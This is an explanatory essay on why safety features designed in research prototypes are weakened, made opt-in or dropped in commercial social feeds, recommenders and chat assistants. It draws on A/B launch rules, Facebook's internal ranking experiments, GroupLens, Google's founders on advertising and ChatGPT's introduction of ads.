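# Why safety features designed in research prototypes disappear on the way to commercial products

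## What a safety feature is and how one can be lost before release

Social platforms, recommender systems and chat assistants are among the most widely used software in the world. A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or goods to show each person. A chat assistant answers requests with text from an AI model. All three can cause harm, and familiar examples include compulsive use, harassment, feeds full of self-harm material and confident false answers. Researchers have designed protections against all of these. Some became ordinary parts of the products, while others exist only in papers and internal documents, or in a settings menu that few people open.

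A safety feature is a part of a design meant to prevent harm to users or others, not to make the product more attractive. The definition is based on purpose because one feature can have both effects. A spam filter, for example, protects people from fraud and also makes an app nicer to use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, who generally believed that ranking posts partly by quality keeps users coming back in the long run. A company can keep a feature like that for commercial reasons alone. A reminder to stop scrolling is harder to justify commercially because it protects people by getting them to use the product less.

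A research prototype is a working version built to test an idea, before any decision to release it. The builder may be an academic or a company's own employee. A commercial product is the version that a company offers to the public or to paying customers and maintains as part of its business. The likely reason a feature never reached a product depends partly on where the prototype was built. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), which traced how patents cite research on human-computer interaction, found that the delay between a paper and the patents that cite it is growing, and that researchers have often moved on from an idea by the time industry takes an interest. If a university prototype's feature is still missing from products after five years, perhaps no company ever looked at it, whereas a company whose own staff built the prototype is much more likely to have decided against it.

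### One feature from proposal to upkeep

In a hypothetical video app with an endless feed, a designer on the wellbeing team reads survey answers from people who wish they had put the phone down earlier. She proposes a full-screen reminder after thirty minutes of unbroken scrolling, with a large button that closes the app and a small one that lets the user carry on. At this stage the reminder is just a written proposal, and engineers will build it only if a manager chooses it over the other things they could build.

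Suppose the manager agrees. The team builds a prototype and gives it to two hundred volunteers. A third of them stop when the reminder appears, and most of those say the next day that they were glad of it. The designer concludes that the idea works.

The next step is an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Such tests typically run for one to two weeks before a launch, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The company's analysts compare engagement, or measured use of the product, such as visits, time spent, likes, comments or messages. They also check the guardrail metrics, which are numbers that a proposed change must not worsen, even if it improves others. If time spent is a guardrail metric and falls by 1% among users who get the reminder, the reminder fails under the company's rules even though it did what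 its designer wanted. Regret, which the volunteers reported, takes a survey to measure and may not be part of the comparison.

The result goes to a launch review, where product managers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff can approve the reminder, refuse it or ask for changes. In this example, they ask for it to appear after sixty minutes instead of thirty, as a banner instead of a full screen, with a button that silences it for the rest of the day. Each change recovers some of the lost time by letting more people keep scrolling.

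Somebody must also choose the default, the setting that applies unless the user changes it. An opt-in feature is off until the user turns it on. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, a few percent of users at most use the controls that shape their feeds. So if the reminder ships as an opt-in feature, hardly anyone will see it, however good the design.

After release, the reminder needs upkeep. The company may keep some users on the old version, called a holdout group, to measure the long-run effect, usually over six to twelve months. A year later, the company adds a video tab, and the reminder's timer does not count the minutes people spend there. Fixing this is a small job, but the designer has moved to another team and no one is responsible for the reminder anymore.

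### Five outcomes

The reminder could have been lost at several points on this path, and the losses look quite different from outside.

| Outcome | What becomes of the reminder | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Never released | No manager assigns engineers, or the launch review refuses it | Usually nothing, unless documents leak or come out in court |
| Released in weaker form | It ships as a banner after sixty minutes, with a button to silence it | The banner, but not the design it replaced |
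| Released as an opt-in | It ships whole, but stays off until the user finds the setting | The setting, but rarely how many people use it |
| Withdrawn later | The company switches it off, or lets it stop working | A gap that shows up only under repeated testing |
| Removed by another developer | A second company builds its own app on the same feed and leaves the reminder out | The second app, often with no trace of the original feature |

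These outcomes can combine, since a weakened reminder can also be opt-in. People inside and outside a company may also describe the same outcome differently. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, told Reuters in an interview carried by Daily Sabah that "good safety ideas got whittled down to ineffective features by management". Meta's spokesman replied that the company had responded to Béjar's concerns with actions to make its products safer. Both statements can be true, because releasing a weakened feature is still an action. To judge how much a feature was weakened, one would need to see its first design.

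Unlike the other kinds of removal, removal by another developer can happen when the company that built the feature may have wanted to keep it. This is uncommon with feeds, because platforms seldom let others display them, but routine with AI models. Model developers sell access to their models to other firms, which add their own interfaces, and a warning built into the original chat window is lost. The second firm may also turn the model into an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A warning written for people does little in an agent because there may be no one to read it.

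### Inside a feed and a chat assistant

The reminder is added on top of a feed and doesn't change the feed itself. Many other safety features are part of the ranking or part of an AI model's training. Knowing how ranking and training work helps explain how those features can weaken.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the code that X has published and found that the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts when a user opens the main timeline. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their totals. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives three of the weights for the 2023 version: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost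 and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a quarrelsome post has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like. Its score is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A pleasant post with chances of 0.5%, 3% and 30% scores about 0.25, so the quarrelsome post ranks higher. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the figure for replies to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the quarrelsome post would score 0.16 and the pleasant one about 0.21, so the pleasant post would rank higher.

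Companies may well care about things other than engagement, such as revenue, contented users or even civic goals. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that nobody has a good way to connect the choice of one post at one moment to any of those. Companies use engagement as a proxy because it gives feedback on every post. They seldom rank posts by engagement alone. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, lists a language model's estimate of how informative a post is, alongside predictions of whether a user will open the comments or scroll to the next post.

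A common safety feature inside a feed is demotion, which lowers a post's ranking score so that fewer people see it, without removing it. For example, halving a quarrelsome post's score can put it below a pleasant one. The posts to demote are often chosen by a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as harmful or harmless. The strength of the demotion can matter a great deal. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees a post barely changed how far it spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The simulation is deliberately simple, and real networks will have other thresholds. Still, a company that eased a demotion from 20% to 10% could lose most of the benefit while truthfully listing the feature as live, and users could not tell from looking at the feed.

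Developers first train a chat assistant's neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, makes the model fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but the model only continues text and may follow a question with more questions. Developers then usually train it on example conversations, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. In the standard form, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score *r*. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers have a high average value of *r* − *βD*, where *D* measures how much the assistant differs from the model they started with and *β* sets the penalty for that difference.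 Developers of current models also use AI systems for some of the rating, and add training on tasks whose results a computer can check.

RLHF is an alignment technique, a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for checking that it does. Developers can also use it to add safety features. If the instructions to raters favour a refusal over a recipe for poison, the assistant learns to refuse. Other protections sit outside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers. Any of these can make a system more expensive, slower or less useful. Researchers call such losses the alignment tax when they come from making a system aligned. The 1% of viewing time lost to the reminder is much the same kind of loss.

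### Where the evidence comes from

Companies make most of these decisions in private. The public record consists of leaked documents, court exhibits, sworn testimony, companies' own posts and published code, and tests by outsiders, and each source is biased in a different way.

Litigation brings up failures because plaintiffs' lawyers search a company's files for signs that it knew of a harm and did too little, and nobody sues over a protection that shipped and worked. The lawyers also choose which feature and which figure to present to a jury. At the 2026 trial of Meta over teenagers' safety, a former Meta data scientist testified that roughly two in every thousand teenage users took up Instagram's tools against excessive use. The Next Web's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer described the same figure as hundreds of thousands of teens,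 and that the witness agreed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to the focus on one feature among many, according to Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026).

The selection of exhibits can also favour the company. The same data scientist alleged that Instagram staff routinely labelled whatever the company would not want the public to see as attorney-client privileged. If so, the exhibits may leave out some of the most damaging material. A settlement also ended this trial before the expected testimony of a key witness, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

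Features that companies keep leave much less evidence than features that are lost. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms give substantial weight to quality in ranking, even though this sacrifices some engagement in the short run. They add that much of the practice remains private. This missing evidence is probably the most serious gap in the record. Documents can establish why a particular feature was lost, but not what share of all safety features are lost, because nobody outside the companies has a count of those that were kept.

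Interviews with practitioners are useful for recording the obstacles they describe, but poor at showing which obstacle was decisive. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. Of these, 106 relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Published code does not always show whether a safety feature is in use. Bekavac and Mayer found four filters in X's code that remove posts which Grok, the company's language model, has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Grok's labelling is switched off in the published code, but X sets the real value outside the release, so outsiders can confirm that the filters exist but not that they run. The repository also contains training code for an abuse classifier from 2023 that no released part of the system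 calls.

Outside audits come closer to showing what users encounter. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), campaigners and academic researchers set up test accounts as teenagers, parents and hostile strangers, and tried 47 of Instagram's listed safety features. They rated 30 of them red, a grade that covers both features that did not work and features that were no longer available, so the total is not a count of withdrawals. Whether some features were withdrawn at all is also disputed. The audit described the break reminder Take a Break as apparently discontinued, but Associated Press reported a year later that Meta had made it the default for teenagers. Meta replied to the audit, according to the technology news site DIGIT, that some supposedly discontinued features had become part of newer ones. Since the auditors found a daily time reminder in the teenage accounts, the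 disagreement may be over whether a successor counts as the same feature.

Several kinds of evidence can also come from the same person. Béjar gave the Reuters interview, ran the audit's first round of tests and was the states' first witness against Meta. Agreement between those three sources is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though the academic team repeated the tests independently and Reuters confirmed some of the findings with its own tests.

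## Advertising revenue and the designs of early search and recommender inventors

The reminder in the hypothetical video app reduced viewing time by 1%. The effect on revenue depends on who pays for the app. Suppose ten million people open it every day, each sees twenty ads, and advertisers pay $5 for every thousand ads shown. The app earns $1 million a day, so a 1% loss comes to about $3.7 million a year. The company earns nothing from the reminder's benefit, which is that fewer people regret how they spent the evening.

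A protection that limits data can cost far more than the reminder. If advertisers would pay only $4 per thousand for ads chosen without viewers' watch histories, deleting all those histories would cost $73 million a year, twenty times as much.

If viewers paid a monthly fee instead, revenue would not depend directly on minutes watched, and the reminder might save a little on servers. But the company would still worry that people who watch less are more likely to cancel. When a company sells to businesses, the buyer is often not the user. An employer may pay extra for access controls, but may also want to monitor staff who would prefer privacy. Businesses without advertising can also make bad recommendations. Peitz (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, models a monopolist selling to people with varied tastes, and finds that under certain conditions the firm will sometimes recommend purchases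 that reduce welfare.

Advertisers do pay for some protections, since few brands want to appear beside gore or fraud. OpenAI bars dating apps and adult companion apps from advertising in ChatGPT, and says its stricter rules for sensitive categories protect user trust and "brand safety". This suggests that companies funded by advertising are most likely to drop features that reduce user attention or data collection, and less likely to drop features that remove objectionable content around the ads. Several early designs for recommender systems and search engines can help test this prediction, because they would have limited what a company could collect or control.

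### GroupLens and its competing rating services

GroupLens was a research prototype from MIT and the University of Minnesota that helped people choose what to read on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion boards. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and servers called Better Bit Bureaus used the ratings to predict what each person would like (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, *GroupLens*, 1994). A server calculated how closely two people's past ratings agreed, as a correlation between −1 and 1, and used the correlations to weight other readers' ratings of a new article. In the paper's example, Ken has tended to agree with Meg and disagree with Lee, so an article that Meg liked and Lee disliked gets a high predicted score for Ken.

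Some of the design protected users. Readers rated under pseudonyms, so a server could match people with similar tastes without knowing who they were. Anyone could also set up a competing server, and a reader who distrusted one could connect to another. Resnick, Zeckhauser and Avery (1995), in *Roles for Electronic Brokers*, applied the idea to television. Anyone could publish ratings of programmes for violence or other qualities, and parents could set the TV to follow a campaign group, a celebrity or their neighbours. The three also recommended keeping the suggestion service separate from the companies that supply the content, because a service owned by, say, Disney might well become biased.

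Companies kept the prediction method and dropped most of the rest of the design. By 1999 GroupLens had grown into a company, NetPerceptions, whose software ran in several popular online shops, according to SIGIR's *Workshop on Recommender Systems*. Advertising is a poor explanation for this change because the company's customers were shops. Shops did have a commercial reason to keep their customers' ratings private, since sharing them would have helped rivals. But the open design also had problems largely unrelated to revenue.

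According to *GroupLens* (1997), a later paper from the project, people were "extremely reluctant" to switch to new software for reading Usenet, so the system had to work with the programs they already used. Ratings could also create too much traffic. If each user rated 100 articles a day at 100 bytes per rating, ten thousand users would generate 100 MB a day, as much as all of Usenet at the time, and a million users would generate 10 GB.

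Getting enough ratings may have been harder still, because the person who reads an article first takes a risk that mostly benefits others. In an example from Resnick, Zeckhauser and Avery, a message is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two readers gains 10 from reading a good one and loses 12 from reading a bad one. Whoever reads first can expect to lose 1, while the other, who waits for the verdict, can expect to gain 5. So both wait and nobody reads the message, even though the pair could expect a total gain of 4 if one of them read it first. Something similar happened in the four-person pilot in Minnesota, which dropped a busy film group because no participant was willing to read a quarter of its posts.

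Companies largely dealt with the shortage of ratings by recording behaviour instead. GroupLens already logged how long people spent on each article, but its servers did not use the figure. Users supply reading time without any effort, but relying on it took away some of their control. GroupLens users were supposed to give "the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted", so someone could read a distressing article to the end and still rate it 1. A system that used only reading time would treat the same person as interested. Behavioural data is especially useful to a company that sells ads, but the shortage of ratings was reason enough to want it.

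Somebody also had to pay for the service, and Resnick, Zeckhauser and Avery showed why a simple fee might fail. Suppose a shared good, such as a set of ratings, costs 7 to produce, and two people value it at 3 and 5. It is worth producing because together they value it at 8. But if both must pay the same price and neither can be forced to join, the price cannot exceed 3, which raises only 6. Advertising avoids this problem because readers pay nothing.

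The pseudonyms had weaknesses too. An observer might guess who somebody was from their past ratings. Resnick and Varian (1997), in *Recommender systems*, listed pseudonyms as one design option, alongside anonymous and named recommendations, and warned that content owners might generate "mountains of positive recommendations" for their own material and negative ones for their competitors'. Such manipulation is easier when nobody has to give a real name, and a single company can look for fake accounts more easily than a loose network of servers can.

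Accuracy is another reason to collect data, and it would tempt even a company without advertisers. Friedman, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2015) noted that more, richer and fresher data generally improves recommendations but also increases the privacy risk. *PocketLens* (2004), by the GroupLens researchers Miller, Konstan and Riedl, described recommenders that could run on a palmtop computer and protect privacy by storing personal information there. The companies behind the big ad-funded feeds instead keep such data on their own servers. Advertising probably explains this loss better than any other loss from the early designs, because a company that never sees the data can't use it to sell ads.

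The choice between rating services has mostly been reduced to controls inside one company's recommender, such as YouTube's buttons for rejecting a video. In some places, users also have a legal right to a feed without personalisation.

### Explanations and the limits of accuracy

The Minnesota researchers also worked on explaining recommendations to users. In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl showed users of a film site 21 kinds of explanation and asked how likely they would be to see the film after each one. A simple chart of ratings from people with similar tastes did best. Commercial services kept short explanations, such as a note that a film appears because the viewer watched another one. This fits a commercial motive well, since the experiment measured persuasion, which sellers also want. Fuller explanations are rarer, but revenue is only one possible reason. An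 accurate explanation would also help spammers, and it would be hard to read because a modern feed combines so many predictions.

In 2006 Sean McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued that researchers had relied too heavily on accuracy when judging recommender systems. A travel site might rank a customer's favourite places perfectly and still be useless because the customer had already visited them all. They wanted researchers to ask whether recommendations were varied, new to the user and suited to the task. *Evaluating collaborative filtering recommender systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004) had already reviewed ways to judge a system on more than the quality of its predictions.

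The narrow focus on accuracy began in universities, though advertising may well reinforce it. The 1994 GroupLens paper named the ability to predict deleted ratings as the primary benchmark for any algorithm. Researchers can calculate that from stored data, but they have to ask people whether a recommendation was useful. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, writing as Google researchers in *Recommender Ecosystems*, said that much research and deployment still focuses on short-sighted optimisation of individual recommendations, which leaves users significantly worse off in the long run.

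### Brin and Page on advertising

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page built the prototype of Google as doctoral students at Stanford. Their paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) includes an appendix on advertising. The prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. It ranked first because their algorithm, which uses links between pages much as scholars use citations, gave it a high importance score. Brin and Page wrote that a search engine that sold phone ads would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They expected ad-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

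Brin and Page also argued that advertising could bias results even when nobody meant to favour a particular advertiser. One major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for searches on the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad on those searches. A better engine would have made the ad unnecessary. More generally, the better the results, the fewer ads people need to find what they want, so improving a search engine can reduce its income. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm".

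When Google became a company funded by advertising, it kept the prototype's link-based ranking but dropped the academic setting and much of the transparency. Ad revenue was only one reason for these changes. The prototype depended on research funding and donated equipment, and it took between 1 and 10 seconds to answer most queries. Brin and Page were aiming for several hundred queries a second, and a university would have struggled to pay for a service used worldwide. Secrecy was also meant to stop people from using detailed knowledge of the ranking to manipulate it.

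It is harder to tell whether Brin and Page's prediction of bias came true. The appendix describes an incentive and gives examples from other companies. One of these, OpenText, reportedly sold the top places in its results and failed as a search engine after an uproar. This suggests that blatant bias can be bad for business, but Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, since even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. Battelle (2007), in *For What It's Worth*, returned to the appendix partly because of the "increasing creep" in the number of ads on Google. More ads leave less room for unpaid results, but they are not evidence that the unpaid results favour advertisers.

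### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". The company later adopted advertising after internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar instead said the company needed a strong business model to bring AI to people who can't pay. The two reasons are compatible, since free users cost money to serve.

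OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out limits on ads in January. Ads would be clearly labelled and would not influence answers. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them user data. It would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and would always offer a way to avoid ads. During the test, it would show no ads to users it believed were under 18, and none near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The test began on 9 February for American adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier.

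Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing ads in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. Hitzig argued that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs in a way they had never told a search engine, and that ads built on this record could manipulate them. Hitzig did not think all advertising was wrong, and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that the revenue would later give the company strong reasons to override them, as at Facebook. Hitzig proposed using revenue from business customers to subsidise free access, or giving an independent body binding control over the use of personal data.

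Battelle (2026) raised a similar suspicion in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*. The first ads looked harmless, much like Google's 25 years earlier, but OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and "buying models".

Ad revenue grew quickly, reaching an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is large for a new business but only a fourteenth of the projected loss, so the pressure to sell more ads is unlikely to ease soon.

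OpenAI soon loosened its rule on ads near sensitive topics. In April it stopped categorically blocking ads near medical, legal and financial advice (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). Financial firms gained wider access in May, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. On a help page, OpenAI now rules out ads near "personal health, mental health, or politics", although its original promise covered health in general. Presumably, an ad can now appear when a user asks which blood-pressure monitor to buy, but should not appear when the user discusses their own blood pressure.

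The marketing software firm SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, according to the same Search Engine Journal article. These prompts were related to shopping, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking its narrower rule. OpenAI also said in February that it would expand "as safeguards mature", so it can describe the change as planned. But *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the OpenAI page that announced the test, still included the broader promise in May.

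OpenAI first expanded and then narrowed the personal data it used to choose ads. In January it planned to match ads to the current conversation. By February it was also using past chats and interactions with ads. At the end of August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a policy of using the current topic but not past chats or memories. OpenAI opened ad sales across Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa that same day, so privacy law may have influenced the change.

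OpenAI disclosed in its American privacy policy of 30 April that it receives purchase data from advertisers to measure how well ads work, and that it shares identifiers such as cookie and device IDs with marketing partners. The Keyword reported that marketing cookies are on by default for free users. OpenAI says it shares these identifiers to promote its own products elsewhere, and that users can opt out. These practices don't give advertisers users' conversations, so the January promise holds as written, though many users may have understood it more broadly. In February OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting. In June it published terms for a tool that would let advertisers upload customer lists and build audiences from them, according to Digital Applied (2026), which found no confirmed launch at that point.

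Users can still avoid ads by paying for a higher tier, or by staying on the free tier and accepting fewer messages a day. The pledge on time spent is harder to track. The February announcement did not repeat it, although it said that the test put the January principles into practice. New formats also give advertisers a larger part in the conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September of sponsored agents, which let users who click an ad chat with a business's own agent. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual ads, which its illustration shows on screen while ChatGPT generates an image.

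OpenAI still promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and no public evidence shows that it has broken this promise. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several messages and runs the auction for the ad space. Outsiders can study where the ads appear, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) analyses on a large scale who sees them. Checking whether ads influence the answers is harder. An auditor could compare answers from the free tier with answers from the paid tiers that carry no ads, but the tiers may not run the same model, so a difference would not prove that advertisers had caused it.

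## How product experiments screen out safety features

A company that depends on advertising can write its interest in visits and viewing time into the rules for A/B tests. Teams then apply these rules to every change, from a new font to a filter for self-harm posts, so the company doesn't have to discuss money each time a team proposes a safety feature.

### The launch rule

In its usual form, the rule has two conditions. Let Δ*T* be the change in the number that the team wants to improve, and Δ*G*ᵢ the percentage change in guardrail metric *i*. The tolerance *ε*ᵢ is the largest drop in that metric that the company will accept. The company releases the change if

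Δ*T* > 0 and Δ*G*ᵢ ≥ −*ε*ᵢ for every guardrail *i*.

Under the formula, a large gain in *T* cannot make up for a small breach of a guardrail. For example, a hypothetical social app has 200 million visits a day, and its users see 10 million harmful posts a day. The safety team tests demoting those posts at three strengths. Visits are a guardrail metric with a tolerance of 0.1%.

| Cut in a harmful post's score (invented figures) | Harmful views prevented per day | Change in visits | Result |
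|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 million | −0.60% | Refused |
| 50% | 2.2 million | −0.30% | Refused |
| 20% | 0.9 million | −0.08% | Released |

The strongest setting prevents more than four times as much harm as the weakest. It also reduces visits by 1.2 million a day, or one visit for every 3.3 harmful views prevented. Some managers might accept that loss and others might not, but under the rule nobody has to decide. A rejected feature can return as an option that users must turn on themselves, as happened with Project Daisy, Instagram's trial of hiding like counts.

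Companies have sensible reasons to tolerate only small drops in visits. A platform may release hundreds of changes a year, and 100 changes that each reduce visits by 0.1% would together reduce them by about 9.5%. A drop in visits can also signal that a feature is bad for users. If the classifier often mistakes harmless posts for harmful ones, people will miss news from their friends and come back less often.

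The decision also depends on how a company treats uncertainty. Suppose the test of the weakest setting gives a margin of error from −0.18% to +0.02%. A lenient company blocks a feature only when the test clearly shows a drop beyond the tolerance, so it would release this one. A strict company requires proof that the drop is smaller than the tolerance, so it would reject the feature or run a larger test.

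TikTok's leaders initially required that new screen-time tools, which were supposed to reduce use, cut it by no more than 5%, according to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compared internal documents from American lawsuits with the companies' risk reports to European regulators. If the 5% was an average over all users, a tool that got everybody to watch 10% less would fail, while one that halved the viewing of the heaviest users could pass if they accounted for less than a tenth of total use. Kentucky's complaint against TikTok alleges that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved one feature only on condition that its effect on "core metrics" was minimal, according to Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024).

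### Why lost visits show up before reduced harm

The rule also favours whatever a company can measure quickly. To compare two equal groups, analysts need roughly

*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

people in each group, where *δ* is the difference they hope to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With that many people, they have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference.

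Suppose the invented app puts a million people in each group for two weeks, and they average 20 visits each, with a standard deviation of 20. A 0.5% fall is 0.1 visits per person, so the test needs 16 × 400 / 0.01 = 640,000 people per group. Because the app logs every visit, the test can use data from all million people in each group, and it would detect the fall about 94% of the time.

The company can measure the harm only by asking people. Suppose 10% of users report that a post upset them in the past week, and the feature cuts this to 9%, a relative improvement twenty times as large as the fall in visits. The variance *σ*² of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), about 0.086 here, so the test needs 16 × 0.086 / 0.0001, or about 13,800 answers per group. That is far fewer than 640,000 people, but the app surveys only 2% of its users every two weeks and a tenth of those reply. This yields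 2,000 answers per group every two weeks, so the analysts need about 14 weeks. After two weeks, they have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the benefit, so they will probably tell the launch review that visits fell and harm did not significantly change.

Severe harms are rarer and therefore harder to study. If an event happens to one user in 100,000 during the test, analysts would need about 4.8 million people in each group to detect the effect of a feature that prevents half of all cases, even if they could record every case.

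A company can narrow the gap by surveying more people or running the test longer. It can also train a model on a few thousand survey replies to predict how people would answer about each post.

### P(Bad for the World)

Facebook trained such a model in 2020, in a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Engineers and data scientists posted the results on the company's internal network that November, and *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described them.

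Facebook surveyed users about whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and used it to demote those posts in News Feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched that metric, called sessions.

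The team wrote in its summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". So the team tried a second version, which demoted more posts but less strongly. It left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved the second version.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. The first point is compatible with the summary, because a fall in sessions can be decisive even if the company also considered other factors. The second matters less here, since the account of the experiments is based on a written summary by the team that ran them.

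The summary also suggests that the team itself chose the weaker version, before any executive had refused the stronger one. If employees know which metrics will get a proposal rejected, they have good reason to weaken it before the launch review, and the review records will then show an approval. Executives did veto other proposals that autumn, reportedly for political reasons.

The size of the fall in sessions is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook gave up a large benefit to avoid a tiny loss. "Bad for the world" also doesn't mean quite the same thing as "harmful." A partisan might call an accurate news story bad for the world, and a model trained on such answers could demote whatever large groups of people dislike.

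### Meaningful social interactions

One of the numbers that Facebook protected in this way began partly as an attempt to make the site healthier. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that News Feed would favour interactions between friends and family, citing research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being. He expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz) reported another reason, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

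Facebook measured success with a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 60 likes gets 60 points. A post that starts an argument, with 10 likes, 4 angry reactions and 5 significant comments, gets 10 + 20 + 150 = 180.

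By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved. Yet many users said in company surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse. Researchers at the company found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it earned comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had pushed the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

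Data scientists on Facebook's integrity team, which worked on harmful content, traced part of the problem to a prediction called downstream MSI. The algorithm chose which posts to show someone partly by estimating how much people further down a chain of reshares would comment on or share them. Suppose Anna's own response to an angry post is worth 2 expected points, and responses further down the chain add 6. A friend's news is worth 4 points from Anna and 1 from others. With the downstream prediction, the angry post ranks above the friend's news, 8 points to 5, even though it would rank below it, 2 to 4, on Anna's response alone.

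Early tests found that weakening the downstream prediction for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The change missed civic posts that the classifier failed to recognise. An internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, pointed out that the civic classifier had low coverage in many countries at risk of violence. It proposed a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with the prediction removed for all content in one group. The team planned to judge the results on MSI and sessions as well as on inflammatory content and misinformation.

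In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other kinds of content. Her memo afterwards recorded that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This launch rule allowed only small losses in MSI. Facebook had introduced that score in the name of well-being, but was now treating a material drop in it as a reason not to fix the damage the score was doing.

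Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any ranking system to some extent, and that the integrity team existed to find and limit the damage. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company now felt that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

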